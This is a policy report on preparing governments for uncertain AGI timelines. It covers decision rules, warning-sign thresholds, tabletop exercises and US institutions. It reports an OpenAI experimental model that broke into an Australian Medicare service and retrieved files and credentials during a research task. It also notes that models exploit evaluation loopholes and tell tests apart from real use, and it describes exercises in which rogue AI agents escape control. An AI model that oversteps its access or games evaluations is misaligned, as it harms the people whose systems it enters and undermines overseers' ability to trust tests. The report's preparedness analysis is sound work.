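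The rule comes from the work of the statistician L. J. Savage, who also described its faults, several of which Lempert and colleagues list. The rule can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster. For example, even if everyone came to think AGI in 2029 had a one-in-a-million chance, the regret of 80 would count against waiting as heavily as before. The result also does not depend on how many people hold a view, and participants can manipulate it by misstating their own views.

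The list of futures is also likely to be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for frontier AI nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone assign probabilities to them. The paper recommends that people work systematically through imagined disasters and that analysts then estimate the losses and likelihood of each. This might add to the table a future in which China attacks because it fears the American crash programme, and the crash programme's largest regret could then be far higher than 60. The list will still be incomplete after this exercise, so officials should treat the "largest regret" as the largest among the futures people have thought of.

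### When officials dispute the cost

Modest preparation might cost more than it appears to. Suppose it includes testing rules that delay useful products, raising its loss in a world without AGI from $5 billion to $30 billion. If the chance of AGI arriving in 2036 is still 30%, waiting has the lowest expected loss when the chance of arrival in 2029 is below 15%. The crash programme is best when that chance is above 42.5%, and modest preparation is best only in between.

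The two advisers who agreed earlier now disagree. The one who puts the chance of AGI in 2029 at 5% would wait, and the one who puts it at 45% would start the crash programme. Their dispute about the date did not matter until the cost changed. This is useful because costs are easier to investigate than the date. An auditor can estimate within a year how much a testing rule delays new products, but nobody can check a forecast of AGI that soon.

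The change does not affect the choice under minimax regret. The largest regret from modest preparation is still 30, and modest preparation would remain the choice until its cost without AGI passed $60 billion. An official who followed the rule could therefore spend $30 billion on preparations that almost everyone expected to be useless. The rule is attractive because it avoids an argument about probabilities, but this is hard to defend when preparation is expensive.

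Both calculations also assume that the government's choice does not affect when AGI arrives. Suppose the crash programme raises the chance of AGI in 2029 from 20% to 40% and lowers the chance of no AGI by 2050 from 50% to 30%. The programme's expected loss falls from $41.5 billion to $33.5 billion. The programme looks better because it has made the most dangerous future more likely, and the money is treated as wasted in the table only if AGI does not arrive. It is fairer to compare the $33.5 billion with the $32 billion the government could expect to lose by waiting at the original odds.

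To make that comparison, officials need forecasts of what would happen under different policies. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend asking how the expected dates would change under different investments or diplomatic agreements. They think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a 20% chance of an event does not show whether a particular decision would change that chance.

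### Robust decision making

A table with three futures and three policies is easy to read but leaves out most of what could happen. In robust decision making, a method Lempert and colleagues described in 2003, a computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios. Each combines a guess about how the world works with a policy the government might try.

The analysts begin by asking the people involved in the decision for four kinds of information. For AGI, these might be:

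- levers, the actions a government can take, such as funding model tests or limiting exports of chips;
- uncertainties outside its control, such as the arrival date or how quickly other countries copy a breakthrough;
- measures of success, such as lives saved, economic growth or civil liberties;
- relationships between them, such as how a rival responds when the government spends more.

The computer then calculates each policy's regret in many futures and according to different people's values. When a policy has low regret in most futures, the analysts search for the ones where it fails. They use the failures to improve the policy, then repeat the search. Lempert and colleagues advise including some futures that seem implausible, because omitting an important future is a worse mistake than testing an irrelevant one.

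Lempert and colleagues used the method to study how the world could grow richer over a century without ruining its environment. Staff at RAND stood in for people with conflicting views, and the analysts judged the results by four sets of values. They rejected several policies before finding one that did well in most futures. It set environmental targets for the first ten years and called for annual adjustments to meet them, unless the cost became too high. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) call this cost limit a "safety valve". The stand-ins then invented surprises that broke with existing trends, and the analysts tested the policy against those too.

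The exercise was a demonstration, and Lempert and colleagues say it lacked the detail that a real policy would need. An AGI version would be harder to build because so little is known about some of the relationships it would have to model, such as how China would react to an American crash programme. If the model gets one of these wrong, a computer could run a million scenarios that all contain the same mistake. Lempert and colleagues also acknowledge that there are no widely accepted standards for judging the software that generates the scenarios.

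Officials can apply part of the method without a large model. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion, and trying several sets of probabilities. The widely differing forecasts from the security professionals and the expert panel provide two sets. As a rough test, officials can count any arrival by 2032 as the 2029 case in the invented example, and any arrival from 2033 to 2050 as the 2036 case. The panel's answers then give chances of about 9% for the 2029 case, 31% for the 2036 case and 60% for no AGI by 2050. The security professionals' answers give about 50%, 40% and 10%, if the 10% chance they left for dates after 2040 counts as no AGI by 2050.

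| Policy | Expected loss, expert panel's odds | Expected loss, security professionals' odds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 21.4 | 66.0 |
| Modest preparation | 10.6 | 29.5 |
| Crash programme | 45.6 | 26.0 |

With the original losses, modest preparation has the lower expected loss under the panel's odds, and the crash programme has a slightly lower one under the security professionals' odds. If the government prepares modestly and the security professionals are right, it can expect to lose $3.5 billion more than it had to, compared with $35 billion more if it starts the crash programme and the panel is right. An official who trusts both groups equally, or neither, therefore has good reason to prepare modestly.

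Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AGI, but they offer principles rather than a computed comparison of policies. They want officials to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan this way, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to choose plausible, serious scenarios, especially ones for which nobody has prepared well. They also think that planning for a difficult future often produces tools that are useful in an easier one.

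Their study was also an experiment in which language models did most of the drafting while researchers directed, checked and revised the work. Sarma and colleagues warn that events could overtake much of the preparation they recommend if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some credible forecasters expect.

### Plans that buy options

A government can often do well in more futures by deciding in stages. Lempert and colleagues compare this to a company that tries a new product in one city. The company expands if the product sells well, and otherwise loses only the cost of the trial.

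The secure computing site described at the start could work the same way. Suppose it costs $1 billion, takes five years to open, and would prevent $4 billion of damage if AGI arrived during its useful life. If the chance of that is 20%, building the site now has an expected benefit of $0.8 billion, less than its cost. But the government could spend $100 million on the first three years of work, which cover land, an electricity connection, designs and security clearances, and then stop. If AGI began to look close, it could spend the other $900 million and open the site two years later.

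The cheap first stage has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × (4 − 0.9) − 0.1, or $0.52 billion, while building the whole site now has an expected net loss of $0.2 billion. The first figure assumes that officials always get at least two years' warning and never mistake a false alarm for a real one. If they got enough warning only half the time, the first stage would still have an expected net benefit of $0.21 billion. The $100 million buys the option to build quickly later, without an obligation to build.

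Lempert and colleagues describe an adaptive planning method, used by the US Army among others, that combines actions to influence which future occurs with actions to limit the damage if a bad one does. For example, a government might negotiate a hotline with China to make a war less likely, and keep paper records so that hospitals could work through a cyberattack. The method also includes "signposts", or warning signs that the mix of actions needs to change.

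AI developers can also plan for more than one date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that timelines are uncertain and that very capable AGI could plausibly arrive before 2030. It therefore calls for "anytime" measures that a developer can apply whenever it needs them. Researchers can also pursue ambitious work that might take many years but could make AGI safer if there is time to finish it. A company that did only this work could reach AGI before finishing it.

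Governments can also tie different measures to different kinds of evidence. Sarma and colleagues would have them invest in innovation continuously, whatever the expected date of AGI. Governments would adjust safety and security measures as AI gained new abilities, and adjust help for workers as job losses or other effects appeared in the labour market. A labour ministry, for instance, could design a retraining scheme now and open it when job losses began, without forecasting AGI.

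However, Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive so that they can delay a hard choice or leave it to somebody else. A government has a plan if it has bought the land and written down what would make it start building. If it has only promised to monitor the situation, it will suffer the same losses as any other government that waits. Flexibility can also weaken a government in negotiations, because a rival may make concessions only if the government seems unable to change course.

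### The "no-regrets" options from the Capitol forum

About 80 people attended the Capitol forum on 18 September 2025, including the congressmen Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. The Federation of American Scientists published its report on the forum in January 2026, with funding from the Future of Life Institute.

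The report lists six options for discussion, which the participants had not necessarily endorsed. The federation did not estimate what each would cost if AGI were distant. An option should be called "no-regrets" only if it would cost little in that case and is unlikely to speed up a race between countries, since even an inexpensive measure could do great harm if it brought danger closer. What each option involves is enough to judge roughly whether it meets both conditions.

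| Option | Cost if AGI is distant | Could it speed up a race? |
|---|---|---|
| Define dangerous capabilities and the signs that AI is approaching them | Low, mostly staff time | Unlikely |
| Build government capacity to test AI and set safety standards | Moderate, but agencies need it for AI they already buy | Slightly, if test results reveal a country's lead |
| Run wargames and write contingency plans | Low, and useful for cyberattacks and other emergencies | Slightly, if a rival mistakes a plan for an intention |
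| Exchange information with AI companies | Low to moderate, and useful for present-day incidents | Possibly, if rivals come to see the companies as part of the state |
| Create a government-wide coordination hub | Moderate, and it continues every year | Unlikely, unless the hub starts to direct AI development |
| Coordinate with allies | Low for talks, possibly high for trade restrictions | Talks could slow a race, but restrictions on a rival could speed it up |

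Wargames probably come closest to meeting both criteria. Officials who rehearse a power grid failure will learn something useful whether the cause is an AGI, a criminal gang or a storm. Participants valued exercises partly because they would give officials experience of AI risks before a crisis. Testing AI systems meets the criteria nearly as well. Participants pointed out that the government would not deploy an unreliable weapon, and they wanted a comparable standard for AI.

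The federation suggests secure channels for sharing information, through which companies could report incidents and worrying behaviour without fear of "unclear or punitive responses". Companies may then report more, but they could also use the channels to escape responsibility for negligence. The government could reduce this problem by protecting the report itself while leaving the company liable for any harm it had caused.

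A coordination hub is the hardest of these policies to justify on cost. The federation based its proposal partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence on terrorism from across the government. An AI hub would bring together threat reports, help agencies plan and support joint exercises, but it would not control how companies develop AI. If AGI were 40 years away, a large hub would cost money every year and might duplicate the work of existing offices. A small team with authority to expand would cost less now and still let the government build a larger hub later.

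Coordination with allies covers two different policies. Regular talks and shared warnings of accidents cost little and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Restricting a rival's supply of advanced chips could cost exporters a great deal and convince the rival that it has to hurry. Participants warned that the risk of escalation may increase as AI supply chains become more strategically important. A government that approves "international coordination" as a no-regrets measure should specify which policy it means.

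Even the modest preparation in the invented example is not strictly a no-regrets measure, because it loses $5 billion if AGI does not arrive. "Low-regret" is a better description. A government can adopt a true no-regrets measure without a forecast, but a low-regret measure is a kind of insurance, and the government still has to decide how much is worth buying.

The federation left the most expensive ideas off its list. Participants thought a "Manhattan Project for AI", a centralised state effort to build AGI, would be infeasible and possibly counterproductive because AI research is largely open, international and private. In a paper for participants, the federation's Oliver Stephenson wrote that such projects could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that speeding up AI might bring larger economic and military benefits but also accelerate a destabilising arms race. Such a project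 fails both tests, so only a strong case that AGI is close and that the project would make it safer could justify the expense.

Stephenson also wrote that some measures may be essential if AGI is imminent, yet unnecessary or counterproductive if AI develops gradually. For example, strict limits on who can use advanced models may prevent misuse but can hold back useful innovation and safety research. A government therefore cannot rely on no-regrets measures alone. If AGI arrives in 2029, the steps everyone could agree on may prove too small.

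In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a longer study, *Converging Risks*, again with money from the Future of Life Institute. It looks for policies that would work under different views of where AI is heading. On the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped and may waste a lot of money. On the "normal technology" view, it will spread gradually, as electricity did. On the "autonomous power" view, it may become far more capable than people and escape their control. These views differ about what AI is as well as how soon it will advance, so they are a harder test of a policy than three arrival dates would be.

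The federation examines global risks mainly through the second and third of these views, normal technology and autonomous power. That makes sense for a study of danger, but a no-regrets measure also has to be worthwhile under the mirage view, because preparation is most likely to be wasted if that view is correct. A government laboratory that tests AI would probably still be useful in that case, since it could expose products that did not work, but a costly new agency to control superhuman machines would not be.

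### The evidence dilemma

The federation also asks policymakers to consider whether evidence about a risk will arrive in time for them to change course. It often won't, because AI can improve within months, while evidence about its effects takes longer to collect and assess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may commit itself to measures that do not work or do harm, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm first.

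The report itself shows how quickly evidence can age. It covers work published before December 2025, and in it Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, METR estimated that the early Mythos model could complete tasks that take a person about three hours with 80% reliability. A law based on the half-hour figure could have been out of date before it passed, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

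Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but some of the measures they review avoid the dilemma better than others. The best ones produce evidence. For example, if a government requires companies to report serious AI incidents, it will find out sooner if many are occurring. If few are, it will have spent some money on paperwork but learned that the risk may be lower than it feared. Either result will inform its next decision.

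Testing models before release also produces evidence, but Bengio and colleagues found that test results do not reliably predict what a model will do in real use. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Tests could therefore miss a dangerous ability, and officials who trusted a good result might be less careful than if they had no result. A government can reduce this risk by also monitoring models after release.

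Resilience, such as stronger electricity networks and better-prepared hospitals, also works without a forecast because it limits the damage from many kinds of shock. Using several safeguards at once works without one too, because the others can still protect people when one fails. A government can still overspend on both, though, since uncertainty about the date affects these policies less than uncertainty about the size of the danger.

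Other measures are safer to take early if the government can reverse them. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies could relax these safeguards later if better evidence showed that the danger was small. A legislature can similarly pass a law that expires after three years unless members renew it, so an ineffective rule is less likely to survive merely because nobody gets round to repealing it.

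When a government waits to act, it sometimes cannot undo the result. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall them. Open models also have real benefits, especially for researchers and companies with little money. But if a government has doubts about a particular model, it can delay publication for six months while it gathers evidence and then allow it, whereas it cannot reverse a publication if the evidence later turns out badly.

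## Setting warning signs and rehearsing the response

A government that delays costly measures until it has better evidence should decide beforehand what evidence would be enough. A river town, for example, prepares for floods by choosing a gauge, asking an engineer to read it every hour in heavy rain, and agreeing that the police will close the bridge when the water reaches four metres. The council doesn't have to predict when a flood will happen, but it does have to check occasionally that four metres is still the right level, because new housing upstream may make the river rise faster.

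A plan for AGI needs the same five decisions:

- which warning sign to watch for;
- who measures it;
- the threshold, or how strong the sign must be;
- what action follows, and who can order it;
- when officials will review the arrangement.

Suppose officials worry about AI that can attack water supplies. A government laboratory could test each new frontier model on a copy of a water company's network. If a model working without human help takes control of the pumps in half of its attempts, the laboratory tells the national cyber-defence agency within a day, and the agency helps water companies repair the flaws the model used. Officials review the test every six months because models improve quickly. If officials leave out one of the five decisions, the rest may be useless. Without an agreed action, for instance, the laboratory might send its result to a dozen officials who each wait for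 another to respond.

### Benchmark scores and capability thresholds

Benchmark scores are the easiest warning signs to write into a plan because anyone with access to a model can repeat the test. But a high score does not necessarily mean that a model can do anything important to national security. Participants at the Capitol forum in September 2025 gave the example of the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. A model could get top marks on it and still be unable to run a court case, let alone a cyber campaign.

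The Federation of American Scientists suggested that agencies set thresholds for AI's ability to automate significant parts of research and development, work alone for long periods, and contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. Its participants had preferred these capabilities to benchmarks. A country whose AI could do research might, for example, develop new weapons with far fewer scientists.

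The federation did not put numbers on "significant" or "meaningfully", so two agencies could study the same model and disagree about whether it had met the threshold. Here is one hypothetical way to measure each capability.

| Capability | Possible threshold | Who could measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating research | AI agents solve half of a set of unpublished research problems, to the satisfaction of the scientists who set them | Independent testers | The developer may have a better model that it has not shown them |
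| Long autonomous work | A model completes half of a set of month-long projects without a person correcting it | Testers who can afford month-long tests | Companies may release a better model before the test ends |
| Strategic decisions | Senior officers, who do not know who wrote which plan, prefer the AI's plan to their staff's more than half the time | The armed forces | A plan that impresses officers may fail against a real enemy |

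Forum participants expected such abilities to emerge unevenly. A model might do excellent research but give poor military advice, and a government that waited for all three signs would then act too late. It makes more sense to plan a separate action for each sign.

Officials can also watch for changes in the world. Participants wanted governments to look for more bioweapons activity as AI advances, because an increase could show that AI was helping people who had previously lacked the skills. Such a sign can reveal the effects of a secret model, but only after somebody has begun to misuse it.

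### How much warning a sign must give

A government can afford to wait for a sign only if

reporting time + decision time + lead time ≤ warning time

Warning time is the period between when the sign appears and when the government needs the measure. If the measure takes longer than that to prepare, officials have to begin before the sign appears, by at least the difference. Since they don't know when it will appear, they usually have to begin now, at least on the slowest part of the work. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes a common finding of its research on AGI, that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

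Forecasters can estimate the warning time from the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. Suppose the warning sign is a model that completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time, and the government will need its measures when a model can do the same with year-long tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo expects an automated coder at about the year-long level. Going from one month to one year takes about 3.6 doublings (log₂ 12). If the task length doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed in April 2026, the government gets about 14 months' warning. His earlier assumption of 5.5 months per doubling gives about 20 months.

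The secure computing site described earlier is assumed to take five years to open. If the warning sign gave 14 months' notice, the government would have to start work 46 months before the sign appeared. Under the staged plan, it would already have finished the first three years of work, but the remaining two years of work would still take ten months longer than the warning allows.

The government could choose an earlier sign. At four months per doubling, a sign six doublings before the year-long level would give two years' warning. That sign would be a model that completes tasks of about 31 hours, or four working days (2,000 ÷ 2⁶). METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, so somebody would first have to build a test with longer tasks. An earlier sign is also more likely to be a false alarm, because progress could stall before models reach the year-long level.

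An emergency authority, such as the power to make a company suspend a dangerous model, requires no construction, but legislation is slow too. After the senators published their roadmap in May 2024, Congress took 19 months to order the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI, and a power over private companies would probably be more controversial. Agencies would also need time to write procedures. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave several agencies 60 days to design a process for testing AI models. If Congress took 19 months and the agencies took two, the total would be 21 months, seven months longer than the warning period in the example.

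Congress could avoid this problem by passing the law now and leaving the power dormant until the warning sign appeared. Officials could write the procedures in the meantime, which would cut the remaining lead time to a few days. To limit abuse, the law could state what evidence officials need to use the power and how soon each order expires.

An administration may also act without such a law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Case-by-case action can be quick, but a company that knows in advance what would trigger an order can prepare to comply and can warn the hospitals and banks that use its model.

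### What the US government can observe

US intelligence agencies watch AI work in adversary countries, including work towards AGI, as the senators acknowledged in 2024. The agencies can plausibly detect the construction of a huge data centre, but a better training method would be harder to detect. Participants at the Capitol forum noted that outsiders know little about China's internal debates on AI. They thought China was focusing more on spreading existing AI through its economy than on reaching AGI first. An agency that looked only for a Chinese AGI project could miss a more important change, such as Chinese factories adopting cheap, adequate models much faster than American factories.

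In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. Officials could therefore learn that one company's model had crossed a threshold without knowing whether a rival's had.

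Trump added another source of information with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

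Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and officials choose together. These partners might include power grid operators, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar one.

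This arrangement includes a sign, someone to measure it and a threshold, but the action is weak because it depends on the developer's consent. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. He also set no date for reviewing the threshold. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well on the tests, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials have moved the threshold.

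The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous biological virus, or do most of an AI company's research, might never qualify. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that malicious actors could target federal systems that hold sensitive details of advanced models.

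### The Medicare disclosure delay

A 2026 breach of an Australian government service shows how slowly a warning sign can reach officials. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to the company's statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model should have used published statistics. Instead, it broke into a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

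Emails and text messages later presented to Australia's parliament show what happened next. This timeline draws on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The model breaks into the Medicare service | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
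| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in | 92 |

OpenAI began looking for such incidents only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and its review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. This helps explain the first 54 days, before it recorded the incident. The 29 days it then took to tell the government are harder to excuse. The company emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Australia's AI Safety Institute, seemingly an obvious first contact, also waited nine days for the news.

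Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the break-in.

OpenAI's account also changed. In its email, it wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. Eighteen days later, it stated publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but an official who relied on the email would have underestimated the breach.

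OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

A 92-day reporting delay can make a response late even when the plan seems to allow enough time. If a sign gives four months' warning and the measure takes two months to work, officials appear to have two months to spare. With the delay, the measure would take effect about a month late.

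Executive Order 14409 might not have covered a similar break-in at an American agency. The model entered the Medicare service 16 days after Trump signed the order, while agencies were still designing the voluntary framework. Even a finished framework might not have helped, because the 30-day access period comes before a planned release and OpenAI had no plan to release this model. The order also does not require developers to report what their models do in training.

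A better trigger would require a company to phone a named official within 24 hours of discovering that its model had entered a system without permission, and to send corrections as it learned more. This could have removed most of the 29-day delay, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that. Shortening that earlier period would have required OpenAI to monitor its models more closely while they ran.

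### Rehearsing with RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

Officials can find such problems earlier by rehearsing. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants decide what to do in an invented crisis. RAND had previously used the method to study nuclear proliferation and attacks on information systems, according to its report *Strategic Information Warfare*. RAND's Rich Girven wrote that its researchers had held 52 sessions on nine AGI scenarios by October 2025. RAND now reports hundreds of such simulations on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that the Canadian government co-hosted in 2025.

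A RAND session takes two hours and needs no preparation. Usually, 10 to 16 players act as the president's most senior security advisers, such as the secretaries of state and defence, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis, recommend a response, and then learn how the crisis has developed.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". It begins when a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown.

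The four groups had 50 players in total. Seven were current or former senior government leaders, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth session had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the third.

Players struggled most to work out who had launched the attack. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so a wrong guess could have been disastrous. Players therefore looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating infected data centres and better protecting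 military communications.

Players also wanted to shut down dangerous machines but did not know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off. Many of the robots might have come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a rogue AI might disable a software switch. Players in two sessions also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy infected machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

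A plan could settle some of these questions in advance. Officials could list the systems they would disconnect first, agree with the owners on how to do it, and test whether hospitals could cope. They could also set up a channel to China for reporting rogue AI, which players in every session wanted. Identifying an attacker is harder to prepare for, although the government could recruit people who can analyse an unfamiliar AI model at short notice.

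### Disagreements about thresholds and time

In another scenario, "Two Moonshots", players received fictional intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed that it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI, and asked for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that players in six sessions had to judge whether these technical claims were true. Their definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought they had. Those who expected AGI to give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

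RAND Europe and its partners ran a different exercise with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT to launch large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. Players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on what its maker told them.

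The officials faced a conflict of interest too. Restricting FlowGPT would have meant admitting that they had supervised it badly and harming a company the country had invested in. A threshold agreed before the crisis would make such a restriction harder to avoid, especially if an independent laboratory did the measuring. In the second half of the exercise, restricting FlowGPT could no longer contain the threat, because another developer had released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards.

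In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 players on a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Players identified better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. A system for spotting unusual infections would also help in a natural pandemic, so it is close to a no-regrets measure.

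### What an exercise cannot show

An exercise cannot show how likely a crisis is. Smith and colleagues chose a scenario about losing control of AI because the possible harm was so large, and they acknowledged that nobody knows how such a loss of control might happen. Players who spend two hours fighting rogue machines may come away thinking the danger is more likely, although they have seen no new evidence for it. Girven says explicitly that the exercises are for preparedness, not prediction.

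These sessions also cannot show whether a response would work. The researchers wrote both halves of the scenario in advance, so the rogue agents spread in the second half regardless of what players did in the first. If one group had ordered an effective shutdown, its results would have looked much like everyone else's. Players also did not have to pay for the capabilities they asked for, so Congress cannot use their requests to decide whether to fund backup systems for food supplies or more AI analysts.

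The choice of players also matters, because the researchers favoured people who worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. They also made small changes to the scenario between sessions, and four sessions are too few to separate the effect of those changes from differences between the groups. All four groups struggled to decide who was to blame, which is good evidence that officials need a plan for that problem but much weaker evidence that any particular solution would work.

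RAND's planned next steps would address some of this. Smith and colleagues want to give future players tools for identifying the attacker, or a ready-made response plan to criticise. Researchers could compare how quickly groups with and without the tools reached a decision. An agency could also run an unannounced drill on its own staff. If Services Australia had sent a fake warning to its public inbox in May 2026, it might have found that nobody would read the warning the same day.

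### Moving thresholds and false alarms

Officials may redefine a threshold after a model crosses it, and if they raise it every time, they will never have to act. They will sometimes have good reasons to change it, because a test can turn out to be too easy. But they may also change it because they have got used to the new ability, the habit JASON noticed in 2017.

One safeguard is to apply a new threshold only to later models. If a model crosses the old threshold, officials must either take the agreed action or publish their reasons for refusing. A classified threshold needs a different safeguard, such as a congressional committee that keeps a copy of the original and receives notice of every change.

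Warning signs can also produce false alarms. OpenAI's review found that its models had accessed the systems of four Australian bodies, but the cases varied in seriousness. At the Medicare service, a model clearly broke in. At the national health statistics institute, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. For the Victorian health department, IT-Online reports that it was unclear whether the information should have been accessible. A trigger that counted every suspicious contact would have gone off four times, while one that required a confirmed break-in might have gone off once.

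A trigger can be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving while the secure computing site would be useful. A warning sign appears in 90% of the futures where AGI arrives in that period and in 20% of those where it doesn't. In 1,000 futures, the sign appears correctly in 90 and falsely in 180, so an alarm raises the chance of AGI in that period from 10% to one in three.

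In the staged plan, completing the site costs $900 million and would prevent $4 billion of damage if AGI arrives, so it is worthwhile when the chance of AGI is above 22.5%. The government should complete the site only if the warning sign appears, because the chance is only 10% without it. Two in three alarms are false, but that still leaves a one-in-three chance of AGI when the sign appears, which is above the threshold.

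A much more disruptive action, such as ordering commercial data centres to close, might be justified only if the chance of AGI were above 50%. The government could wait for a second sign before acting. If both signs are equally accurate and their errors are independent, they appear together in 81 of the 100 futures with AGI and 36 of the 900 without it, which raises the chance of AGI to 69%. However, the government would then miss 19 of the futures with AGI instead of ten. Two tests of the same model may also be wrong in the same way, so the second sign should come from a different source, such as intelligence about how a rival is using AI.

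## Which US offices have the job of planning for AGI

Congress has told a committee of Pentagon leaders to prepare for AGI. In autumn 2026, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy across the government, and the Justice Department set up its own task force. Of the three, only the Pentagon committee is known to have instructions that mention AGI.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

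Congress created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense chairs it with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The other 11 named members are the seconds-in-command of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the chief digital and AI officer. The Secretary of Defense can add representatives of other parts of the department.

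The list leaves out the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who normally has to approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It also leaves out anyone from outside the Defense Department, such as staff of the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models.

The U.S. Congress gave the committee six duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI;
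- analyse how the technologies that could lead to AGI may develop;
- assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to build AGI;
- work out how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders;
- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with safeguards, resource needs and measurable goals;
- study the threat from adversaries' AI and develop ways to defend against it.

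Congress also told the committee to consider routes to AGI other than today's language models. These include neuromorphic computing, which uses chips modelled on the brain, and ideas from cognitive science.

The strategy has to cover human control. If an AI system directed a hundred drones, for example, an officer might have only seconds to cancel an attack. The committee must assess whether people could override such a system through technical controls, policy or other means.

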